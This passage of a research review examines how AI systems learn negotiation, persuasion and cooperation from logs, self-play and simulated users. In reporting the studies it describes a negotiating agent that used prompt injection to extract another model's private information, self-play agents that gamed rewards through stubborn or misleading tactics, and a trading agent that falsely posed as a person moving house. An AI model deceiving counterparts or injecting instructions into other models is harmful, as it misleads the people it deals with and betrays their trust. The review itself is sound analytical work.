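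*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026), the most direct recent test with people, used dialogues from an earlier exercise in which people played an emergency operator urging residents to evacuate from a wildfire. At each turn, a value function picks one of several styles of persuasion, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model by 2026 standards, writes the message. When people played the residents, the system's success rate averaged 79 per cent across the characters, compared with 74 per cent for the same language model with a plain prompt and no logs. Chance could easily produce that gap, which amounts to 44 conversations out of 54 against 42. The trained system had come last with simulated residents, which is a reason for caution about results like the haggling ones.

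The AI operators' success rates fell from about 80 per cent to between 47 and 60 per cent when the role-players made new demands or otherwise departed from the expected script. Human operators in the earlier exercise had persuaded 89 per cent of residents, while the AI operators succeeded 72 per cent of the time with the same four characters. The AI operators did especially badly with a driver stranded with elderly passengers, who needed a firm promise of a vehicle. The comparison with human operators is rough, because in the earlier exercise experimenters played the residents by choosing from recorded lines.

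### An assistant trained on support chats

Much larger studies come from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines and served small American businesses. An AI assistant was given to 1,636 of the agents, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. It suggested replies, which they could send, edit or ignore.

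The assistant's makers further trained the language model GPT-3 on support chats labeled with outcomes such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. They gave extra weight to chats by the best agents. This is better than keeping every chat that ended well, because an agent's record covers many customers and so depends less on luck than the outcome of a single chat.

The researchers tracked agents before and after they got the assistant, and compared them with agents who did not have it at the time. Managers chose who got it first, which could bias the comparison, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results. With the assistant, agents solved 15 per cent more problems an hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 per cent, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. The most skilled agents handled slightly more chats an hour, but solved a slightly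 smaller share of the problems and left customers slightly less satisfied. Agents in their first month solved about 0.7 more problems an hour with the assistant (the average for all agents was about two), and agents with over a year's experience gained nothing. New agents with the assistant performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

Several findings suggest that the assistant spread the habits of good agents. Weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. Agents who had closely followed the assistant's suggestions still worked faster when technical faults cut them off than they had before getting the tool, so they had learned something they could use alone. Chats sped up most for moderately rare problems, which a single agent seldom sees but the combined log covers.

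Customers' messages became friendlier, by about half a standard deviation, and customers asked for a manager almost 25 per cent less often. Most of the gain was in speed, however. The share of problems solved rose by only 1.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and customers' satisfaction ratings did not change.

This study rules out a strict version of the second premise, because a model that had learned from logs gave useful guidance in work spanning millions of live exchanges. But agents adopted only 38 per cent of its suggestions, and a person checked everything before a customer read it. An AI system working alone would also have to handle the conversations its own mistakes led to. The best agents did not improve, as one would expect when the system imitates them.

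*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba, in which about half of 5,940 new customer service agents received an AI assistant trained partly on service chats. Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify a problem by 7.9 per cent and raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, though agents used its suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Customers returned with the same problem just as often, so the higher ratings did not mean that more problems were solved. Among the best fifth of agents, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose, apparently because the tool disrupted the way they handled several chats at once.

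### The written record as a store of interaction

A language model that has never seen a company's chats has still trained on many conversations, including forum threads, interviews and published letters. To predict the next line of a conversation, it has to predict how someone will react to the previous one. Reed compares most training text to chess commentary. The comparison fails for written argument, because a forum argument is the activity itself rather than commentary on it. It fits telephone sales and team management better, because most of what people say in that work goes unrecorded or stays in company files.

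The wildfire experiment suggests that models learn a lot about persuasion from general pretraining text. With a plain prompt and no evacuation logs, the model persuaded 42 of 54 role-players, and adding the logs raised that number by at most two. Pretraining is not the only source of this skill, since developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Still, GPT-2, which had seen far less text, bargained poorly even after training on thousands of haggling dialogues.

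Written records of conversations mostly lack outcomes. A forum thread rarely shows whether a silent reader changed their mind, so a developer who wants to train a model on actual persuasion, rather than on text that looks persuasive, has to measure readers' beliefs before and after.

### Why logs age

Unlike old chess games, which still show correctly how chess works, old sales calls are a poor guide to today's buyers. Even recent logs go out of date when products and rules change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the software company they studied had fairly stable products, and that elsewhere an assistant might promote outdated practices from old chats.

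The people in recorded conversations also change, partly because of AI. At Alibaba, customers wrote shorter, simpler messages and sent fewer pictures when agents used an AI assistant, even though the customers could not see it. Chats recorded after the assistant was introduced therefore differ from the ones it learned from. People who know they are talking to a machine may change more. A buyer who has received the same opening fifty times can come to see it as a sign of a bot, even if it once seemed attentive.

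An assistant can also degrade its own future training data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even the best agents followed its suggestions more over time, although this slightly lowered the quality of their work. If these agents stop devising their own solutions, later versions of the assistant will have fewer new solutions to learn from. The researchers saw no such decline during the study, as agents given later versions gained about as much in their first month as those given earlier ones.

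A company can keep its logs current by recording its latest system at work and retraining on the results. This keeps the recorded behaviour close to the learner's own, where offline learning is most reliable. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) improved models using a fixed set of real users' conversations, and its authors expect "major gains" from a deployed model that keeps learning this way. But each round of retraining would have to wait for new conversations with people, so the speed of learning would again depend on how quickly a company can hold them.

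## Negotiation and coordination learned by self-play

A program that practises against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did to learn chess, does not have to wait for people. Two bargaining programs could complete thousands of negotiations overnight. The third premise of the bottleneck argument is that such practice cannot replace feedback from people. This is false for chess, but chess has a property that negotiation lacks.

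### Why self-play is enough for chess

Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Every finite game of this kind has a value v, the average result that the first player can guarantee. If u(x, y) is that player's average result when they use strategy x and the opponent uses strategy y, then some strategy x* satisfies

u(x*, y) ≥ v for every possible y.

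In rock-paper-scissors, v is zero and x* plays each move a third of the time. Any opponent, even one who always plays rock, will win, lose and draw equally often against x*, so the player using it doesn't need to know anything about who they are playing.

Self-play can find x*. If one copy plays rock too often, the other learns to play paper, which teaches the first to play scissors, and so on. The copies may keep cycling like this, but under suitable learning rules the average frequency of each move approaches one third. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) states that self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and memory. The system doesn't need any experience with humans, because the inequality holds for human opponents too.

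When players share a goal, unexpected behaviour can hurt both of them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games in which an agent expects a human to play perfectly. In the competitive game, the agent chooses a move that should earn it 3 points, and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it chooses a move that should earn both players 8, and the human's mistake leaves them with 1.

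### Many workable conventions

Cooperation often depends on both parties using the same convention, even when several would work equally well. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten identical levers without consulting each other, and earn a point only if they pull the same one. Two copies of an AI system that train together might settle on the fourth lever and succeed every time, while another pair might settle on the seventh. A player from the first pair would then always fail with a player from the second, and more training within each pair would only reinforce its choice of lever.

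Words are also conventions. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues point out that agents inventing a language from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English, however much computing power they had.

Bargaining has this problem even between parties who speak the same language. Suppose two parties divide $10 by each naming a demand, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than $10. If one side demands $7, the other can do no better than demand $3. The same reasoning applies to $5 and $5, or $9 and $1, so each of these splits is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its demand alone. Two copies could settle on $7 and $3 and reach a deal every time. But if the copy that demands $7 then meets a person who insists on an even split, both will get nothing.

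### Bargaining agents that drifted from English

An early test of self-play in negotiation came from Facebook's AI laboratory. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided some books, hats and balls. Each person saw only their own values for the items, which totalled 10 points, and scored nothing without a deal. A model learned to imitate these conversations and then practised against a copy of itself, using its score as the reward.

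When both copies learned at the same time, their messages diverged from human language, because the reward depended only on how they divided the items. The researchers therefore froze one copy as a stand-in for a person, and trained the other on the human conversations again after every four updates from bargaining. Separately, they tried planning, in which an agent simulates how the conversation might continue after each of ten possible messages and sends the message with the best average result.

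| Agent | Points against frozen copy | Deals with frozen copy | Points against people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Imitation and practice | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Imitation and planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Imitation, practice and planning | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

The scores in the table count a failed negotiation as zero. Practice raised the agent's score against the frozen copy but not against people. The agents that pursued their own score tended to repeat the same demand in different words until the copy gave in, but people often chose to walk away with nothing. When the agent that combined practice with planning did reach a deal with a person, its toughness got it the better share, an average of 8.0 points to the person's 7.1.

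Freezing one copy had kept the agents' English readable, but the copy did not respond to stubbornness as people do. The practised agent also began saying "Deal" and then making a counter-offer, which annoyed people. Lewis and colleagues suggest it had learned from the human conversations that people rarely haggled further after such messages.

Later researchers called the loss of human language "language drift". Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, describe it as a gradual loss of grammar and meaning in a model that starts from human text and then trains only to complete a task. Grammar is easier to protect than meaning. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) studied a translation game in which agents communicated through an intermediate language and earned a reward only for success at the end. Adding a reward for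 sentences with a high probability under a language model partly preserved the grammar, but the sentences still lost their original meaning. Tying the words to images helped preserve the meaning.

Drift in meaning can be hard to notice. Two bargaining agents might come to use "you can have the hats" to mean "I want the hats", and the transcript would still read as fluent English. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) calls this mutual adaptation pragmatic drift and describes it as the most severe kind of drift. To counter it, the paper leaves a language model unchanged and uses the reward only to choose among sentences the model proposes. This gave the best results with human partners, though it limits the agent to sentences the model is likely to propose.

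Lu and colleagues instead copied the model, trained the copy on the task, and then had the original imitate the copy's output. Repeating this cycle reduced drift and improved task performance.

### Practising with different partners

Carroll and colleagues tested coordination without language in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points for each soup they deliver. They trained some agents only with other agents, and another with a simple model that had learned to imitate human players from a few recorded games between people. Sixty people then each played with one of the agents in five kitchens.

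The agent that had practised with the human model scored significantly higher overall. It did better than the others in three of the kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without a human model usually kept moving in one direction, repeatedly bumping into their human partner until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots, and stood waiting for soup from it while its partner filled the other.

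The differences were smaller with real people than with a simulated human, apparently because people worked out the agents' habits and adapted to them. People can therefore partly compensate for an agent's failure to learn human conventions, at least in a game where they can watch what it does and try again.

Hu and colleagues tried to remove arbitrary conventions without using human data. They worked with Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents trained by a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners, but only 2.52 with agents trained separately by the same method. One agent used a hint about a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but a separately trained partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

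The other-play method relabels the colours at random for each player during practice. Players then can't rely on a secret meaning for blue, because a partner may see blue as red. If one of the ten levers pays 0.9 points and the others pay 1, other-play chooses the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one a stranger can tell apart from the rest. Two players who both choose it earn 0.9 points, whereas two who choose at random among the other nine earn 0.11 on average.

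In Hanabi, other-play raised agents' average score with separately trained partners from 2.52 to 15.32. When the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable, other-play raised the average from 17.65 to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

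To use other-play, designers have to specify which features of a task are interchangeable, as the colours in Hanabi are. The method also avoids arbitrary conventions instead of learning the ones people use. This is a serious limitation in negotiation, because English consists largely of arbitrary conventions that a negotiator has to know.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play to play Overcooked and saved each at the beginning, middle and end of its training. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all 96 saved versions. The separately trained agents had different conventions, and the early versions played badly, so the new agent learned to adapt to partners with different conventions and skill levels.

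In an online study, 114 people played 20 one-minute rounds with various agents. Teams that included the new agent delivered the most soup, and people preferred it to agents trained by ordinary self-play or with a model of human play. In tests with a simulated human, an agent that trained only with the finished versions, without the clumsy partners, helped deliver 4.7 soups per round, compared with 10.6 for the full method.

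This result counts against a strict version of the third premise, since the agent learned to cooperate with strangers without practising with people or their recorded games. It does not show that human data is useless. The researchers had a very small collection of human games, five per kitchen, and set half aside for testing, so the rival human model had little to learn from. They used the other half to build a simulated human, one of the test partners that helped them decide which agents to try with people.

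A small kitchen also allows fewer conventions than a conversation does. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might require an unrealistically large pool of partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a method that aims for variety in the conventions themselves. In a study with 25 people playing in one kitchen, its agent was the only one of four to beat the average score people reached with an expert human partner.

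But people may want something that the game does not reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent ignores this and adds onions to the tomatoes, making a soup that matches no order. Its practice partners had all tried to maximise the score, so none had behaved like this player. Negotiators face the same problem when a seller would rather sell the family piano to a musician than to the highest bidder.

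### Staying close to human play

In the game Diplomacy, seven players control European powers and compete for territory. Each turn, they write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Players need allies to make progress, but allies are free to break their promises. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, as the theory of zero-sum games would suggest. In the seven-player game, a single DORA did no better than average against agents that had learned from human games, but one of those agents lost badly against copies of DORA. Each style of play worked among players who shared it, so a lack of skill does not fully explain DORA's average result.

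Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed a way to plan for a good result while staying close to human play. Let τ(a) be the probability that a person would choose action a, according to a model that imitates recorded games. Let u(a) be the action's utility, meaning the result the agent expects from it. The agent chooses its own probabilities, π(a), to maximise

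Σ π(a) u(a) − λ Σ π(a) log[π(a) / τ(a)]

The first sum is the average utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the agent acts exactly like the human model and grows as their behavior becomes less alike. The number λ sets how heavily the divergence is penalized.

At the best choice of probabilities, the agent cannot gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. That requires u(a) − λ log[π(a) / τ(a)] to be the same for every action, which gives

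π(a) = τ(a) × exp(u(a) / λ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An action's probability is therefore proportional to its human probability multiplied by exp(u(a) / λ).

Suppose people make a modest opening offer 80 per cent of the time and an ambitious one 20 per cent of the time, and the offers have utilities of 1 and 1.5. With λ = 1, the modest offer gets a weight of 0.8 × e^1, or 2.17, and the ambitious one gets 0.2 × e^1.5, or 0.90. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.71 and 0.29, which are still close to human behaviour. With λ = 0.1, the exponents become 10 and 15, and the probabilities become about 0.03 and 0.97.

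Even then, the human model strongly influences very unusual actions. With λ = 0.1, a message that people would send one time in a billion would need a utility about 2.1 points higher than that of one they almost always send to be equally likely. The agent can never choose a message to which the human model assigns zero probability. It can therefore favour the better of two ordinary openings without inventing a private language.

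Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues used this method throughout self-play as well as when choosing moves in actual games. Their agent, Diplodocus, modelled other players as having various values of λ, with some staying close to human habits and others pursuing results more freely, and used a low value for itself. In a tournament of 200 no-press games, each with one AI agent and six people, two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27 and 26 per cent of the available points. An equal share would be 14 per cent, and DORA averaged 13. The two versions ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, but the margins of error were too wide to show that they were better than the best people.

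The full game also requires negotiation in words. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which combines a planning system with a language model. The planning system learned by self-play with a penalty for departing from human behaviour. The language model learned from recorded games containing almost 13 million messages, and it wrote messages to fit the planner's chosen moves. Cicero played 40 games in an online league and sent 5,277 messages. It scored more than twice the average for human players and finished in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game.

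Self-play and recorded games together produced a system that could win a game built around negotiation, but it is less clear that Cicero won by negotiating well. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero playing the remaining powers. Cicero won 20. To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's intended moves before the players talked, then checked whether the player switched to a move that someone had suggested. People persuaded other people in 21.1 per cent of attempts, while Cicero persuaded people in 10.9 per cent.

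Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which Cicero played against itself and only some copies could send messages. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 territories to a copy's final total, which is consistent with no effect. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 territories. These games involved no people, so they do not show how much messages matter to a human ally.

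In the games with people, the players knew an AI was taking part and became good at identifying it. They suspected that 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from people, even though Cicero broke fewer of the promises the researchers could detect. Distrust of machines may therefore explain some of Cicero's weakness at persuasion. The measure also missed agreements that developed over long conversations. Even so, Cicero's results are better evidence for learning strategy without live practice than for learning persuasion that way.

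### Language models as negotiators

Large language models can bargain in English without special training. In an international competition run by researchers at MIT, 253 participants wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all based on the small model GPT-4o-mini. They could test drafts against other agents and revise them before the final round, so people could improve the agents through AI-to-AI practice without changing the model. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, analysed about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease or a job offer.

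Theories of human negotiation predicted much of what happened. Agents whose instructions stressed warmth made a better impression and reached more deals. This earned them more points overall in the negotiations over leases and jobs, where a good agreement could benefit both sides. But they got less out of the deals they reached than colder agents did, while dominant agents got more. Lewis's agents had shown a similar trade-off when negotiating with people. The toughest one got good terms but lost many deals.

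Theories of human negotiation did not predict the success of tactics that depended on the counterpart being a language model. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that one of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, writing messages designed to make the other model reveal its private information. A person would probably recognise such a request as inappropriate. The overall winner used a more ordinary method, reasoning through its goals and possible concessions before making an offer.

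A language model that practises against copies of itself could learn to rely on prompt injection if the copies are vulnerable to it. Its score would then rise without any improvement in how it deals with people. A check for language drift would not detect the problem, because the model's English would remain clear.

People also took part in the competition, and 259 of them had completed 1,550 negotiations with the agents when the paper appeared. Their ratings of the negotiating experience correlated with AI agents' ratings at 0.54. An AI counterpart's ratings can therefore roughly indicate how a negotiator will come across to people. Because the comparison covered only impressions, it does not show that people would have accepted the same terms as the AI agents.

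In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents trade real belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how its model Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. An agent then bargained for each employee without further instructions. One employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the employee already owned. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

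Anthropic also ran three versions of the market whose deals did not count. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, they got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, in a market where the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices.

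The people represented by the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their overall results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce.

Project Deal therefore suggests that general improvements in a model can make it a better negotiator, at least against other models. It also shows a limit to what agents can learn from live feedback. If Anthropic had used the employees' fairness ratings as the reward, training would have done almost nothing to reinforce what made Opus better. Prices revealed Opus's advantage, but only because Anthropic had run the same market several times, which nobody can do with an ordinary sale.

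### Whether human text prevents drift

The agents in Project Deal wrote recognisable English throughout, including one whose owner had asked it to speak as an unlucky cowboy. But drawing on human text did not always help them. While arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one agent apologised for a late reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that it was playing the part of a person chatting online. Agents talking only to each other can also lose sight of their task. Two that ran a shop together chatted all night about transcendence.

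The models in Project Deal and the MIT competition wrote readable English, but they were not trained on the results of their bargaining, so this does not show that such training would be safe. Earlier experiments suggest that starting from human data slows drift but does not prevent it. Lewis's two copies had both learned from human conversations before they practised, and they still drifted when both could change. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues found the same in no-press Diplomacy when they started an agent from a model of human play and then trained it by self-play without a penalty for departing from human play. The agent became worse at predicting human moves as training continued. Against a mixed group of AI agents it scored 15 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for DORA, which had started from nothing. The two versions of Diplodocus, which kept the penalty throughout, scored 28 and 29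 per cent.

Today's language models start from far more human text than these agents did, and may take longer to drift. But a reward that depends only on the deal still gives them no incentive to keep to human conventions. A lasting penalty for departing from those conventions provides one, and developers can apply it at machine speed because it needs only recorded human behaviour. The penalty also limits what the models can discover, as it did for Jaques's chatbots, and the human model behind it goes out of date, as logs do.

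A penalty on the agent's own behaviour also gives it no information about how a person will respond. Lewis's agent could make the same human-sounding demand five times in a row, and it needed a practice partner that would get fed up and leave. The third premise fails in negotiation only if the practice partner reproduces that reaction as well as the language.

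## Practising on simulated people

Many developers use a user simulator, a language model that plays the human side of a conversation and can get fed up and leave, as a person might. It replies in seconds, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Simulators already play customers, pupils and, in a test of business skill called Vending-Bench, suppliers. If they react as people do, the third premise of the bottleneck argument is false, because an AI system can get feedback on its own actions without waiting for real people.

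In reinforcement learning terms, the simulator takes the place of the environment, so the system learns whatever works on the simulator. The change in its performance when it is used with real people is called the sim-to-real gap. The term comes from robotics, where a robot that walks well in simulation may fall over on a real floor.

### How developers build a simulator and train against it

The simplest simulator is a language model prompted to play a human user. The developer gives it a goal and tells it to make little effort and occasional mistakes. This requires no human data. But models trained to be helpful assistants tend to write clear, cooperative messages even when playing a confused customer. Developers try to correct this by opening each conversation with a real user's first message, or by adding a persona, such as an impatient user who sends only a few words at a time.

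A developer with recorded conversations can instead fine-tune the simulator, which means training an existing model further on those conversations. Unlike a typical chatbot, which learns to predict the assistant's messages, the simulator learns to predict what the user will say and when they will end the conversation.

To train an assistant, the developer has it hold several conversations with the simulator from the same starting point. Another language model, the judge, scores each conversation. One common method then compares each score R_i with the others in its group:

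advantage of conversation i = (R_i − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

If four conversations score 5, 6, 6 and 9, the average is 6.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Training makes the assistant's messages in the last conversation more likely and those in the others less likely. The assistant learns on-policy, meaning from its own behaviour, but models produce both the simulated person's reactions and the scores.

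### An experiment that changed only the simulator

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, judged simulators by how well assistants trained against them worked with real people. They trained copies of one small assistant, with 3 billion parameters, against different simulators and then let people use the trained copies. They kept the judges and scoring rules the same throughout.

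All the main simulators came from one 14-billion-parameter model. Three were role-players: a plain one, one that began with a real user's message, and one that also had a persona. The fourth was fine-tuned on 268,636 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with OpenAI's models. Like the second and third role-players, it continued from a real user's opening message. The simulators and judges received a short summary of what the user wanted, but the assistant had to infer it.

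In the human test, 283 people each chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language, and worked on it for at least five turns with two unnamed assistants side by side. At every turn they picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. Suh and colleagues also tested all the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from WildChat users. Language models check each answer against a list of requirements.

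| Simulator used in training | WildBench requirements met | Wins over untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins over untrained assistant, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | – |
| Plain role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player with real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-player with real opening and persona | 57.7% | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

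Training against the plain role-player did not measurably improve the assistant's performance with people, but training against the fine-tuned simulator clearly did. In direct comparisons, the assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained against the plain role-player 57.3 per cent of the time.

When Suh and colleagues replaced the role-playing model in the persona version with newer, larger ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the trained assistant did not improve significantly. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters produced a better assistant, which won 75 per cent of its WildBench comparisons with the untrained one. They argue that a stronger role-player writes more fluently but not more like a user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model captures more of what users do.

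The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more requirements in creative writing than the one trained with the plain role-player, and 10.2 points more in editing. The two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. One would expect this pattern, because an answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong whatever the user is like, so practice with a more lifelike user adds little.

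The human test, however, compared the fine-tuned simulator's assistant only with the one trained with the plainest role-player, which had also invented its own opening messages. Part of the fine-tuned simulator's advantage with people may therefore come from real openings. Results on WildBench suggest that the openings don't explain all of it, because the fine-tuned simulator's assistant beat the one trained with the persona role-player 58.5 per cent of the time. But WildBench and the simulator's training data both draw on users of the same chatbot, which may bias the comparison.

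A bigger limitation for the bottleneck argument is that these users wanted the assistant to succeed. Unlike a buyer, someone asking for help with a blog post has no budget to protect, and nobody has yet repeated this experiment with buyers or opponents.

### How closely simulators resemble people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, directly measured how closely simulated users resemble real people. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent serves airline and shop customers by looking things up in a database and changing bookings or orders. A simulator normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with three different people doing each task, and then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent.

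Their index, which runs from 0 to 100, averages six scores. Four cover behaviour: style, how much information the customer gives and when, requests for clarification, and reactions when things go wrong. A fifth compares how often the agent succeeds with the simulator and with people, and the last compares their ratings of the agent. For each behaviour, with a rate of M in the simulator and H in people, the score is

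2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49 per cent of its messages, compared with 15.3 per cent for people, which gives it a score of about 48 on that measure. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the whole index. When Zhou and colleagues compared groups of people with one another, the score was 92.7.

The simulators were too easy to deal with. People sent messages of three words or fewer 29 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for GPT-4o. One person, asked for a name and postcode, typed only those, and later answered "I am not sure" when asked which order they meant. In the same task, GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three turns instead of eight. When the agent opened the wrong booking, a person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else for the agent to do. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of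 tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators.

Simulators also rated the agent more highly than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 18 per cent of the scale for overall performance and by 55 per cent of the scale for resemblance to a human. This matters for training as well as testing, because rewarding a system with such ratings gives it less incentive to fix what annoys people.

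τ-bench's own automatic score was no substitute for people's opinions. Of the conversations it marked as failures, people considered 70.6 per cent successful. Customers can be wrong about whether a booking has really changed, and other researchers have found faults in the benchmark's tasks, so not every disagreement counts against the automatic score. But a developer who trains only on that score will learn little about how customers experience the service.

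Zhou and colleagues used these findings to write a prompt that they hoped would make GPT-5-mini simulate people better. On 50 tasks, they told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and get frustrated. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent found in people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from people's 6 per cent, and the score for overall similarity to people dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. Adding personas to real opening messages also brought no significant improvement in Suh's experiment.

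### Why a poor likeness might be a good training partner

The two studies agree about role-players but seem to conflict about fine-tuned simulators. Zhou and colleagues included four models fine-tuned to simulate users or sound human, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below most of the general models. One of the four, UserLM-8B, scored 62.0. It was trained on messages from WildChat users, and Suh and colleagues used the same training method for the simulator that worked best in their study.

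Model size does not explain this. UserLM-8B is small, but Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of about the same size, scored 69.5 on the same index. In Suh's experiment, an assistant trained with a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter simulator was almost as good as one trained with the 14-billion-parameter simulator.

The task explains more, because a τ-bench customer has to follow a page of instructions about flights, order numbers and what to accept, while UserLM-8B had learned from people chatting freely with a bot. It sometimes lost track of its role and introduced itself as the customer service agent. Its messages contained nearly twice as many names, numbers and codes as people's. Agents succeeded less often with the specialised simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to poor instruction-following rather than to realism. Suh and colleagues likewise expected their own simulator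 to struggle on τ-bench, because it had never had to follow such long instructions.

The measure probably contributes as well. The behavioural scores compare how often something happens on average, so a simulator that is rude in the right share of messages gets a perfect score even if its rudeness is unrelated to the agent's mistakes. A learner needs a partner whose reactions depend on what the learner did. Trainees found Louie's simulated clients authentic, but the clients' reactions did not depend in this way on the trainees' empathy. UserLM-8B scored 80.0 on reactions to errors, higher than GPT-4o's 72.4, though that score also counts reactions anywhere in the conversation.

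The results are compatible, and the most likely explanation for the difference is that fine-tuning helps when the recordings match the task. Researchers could settle this by fine-tuning a simulator on real customer-service conversations, training an agent against it and testing the agent on customers. Zhou and colleagues reserved their human conversations for testing to avoid contaminating the benchmark.

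### Role-play with private goals

Researchers who want AI systems to bargain, comfort or persuade often train them in SOTOPIA, an environment from 2024 in which two language models play characters with private goals. One character might want to talk a friend into a trip the friend has already declined. A judge scores the conversation on seven scales. The most important measures how well the character achieved its goal, from 0 to 10.

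Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, trained a small model first on successful conversations between copies of GPT-4, then on the small model's own best conversations. GPT-4 chose the training conversations and also scored the trained model. On the hardest scenarios, with GPT-3.5 as the partner, it gave the trained model 5.71 for reaching its goals and gave itself 5.89. People who read the conversations saw a wider gap, giving the trained model 4.29 and GPT-4 5.25.

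The same thing happened on a smaller scale in *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025). After each conversation, a model used the outcome to assign a separate reward to each message. The rewards covered building a relationship and learning about the other character as well as reaching the goal. Compared with the SOTOPIA-π method, this raised the score from GPT-4o, the judge, from 6.84 to 7.81. Scores from human readers rose about half as much, from 5.41 to 5.89, so some of the improvement was real, at least to people reading the conversations.

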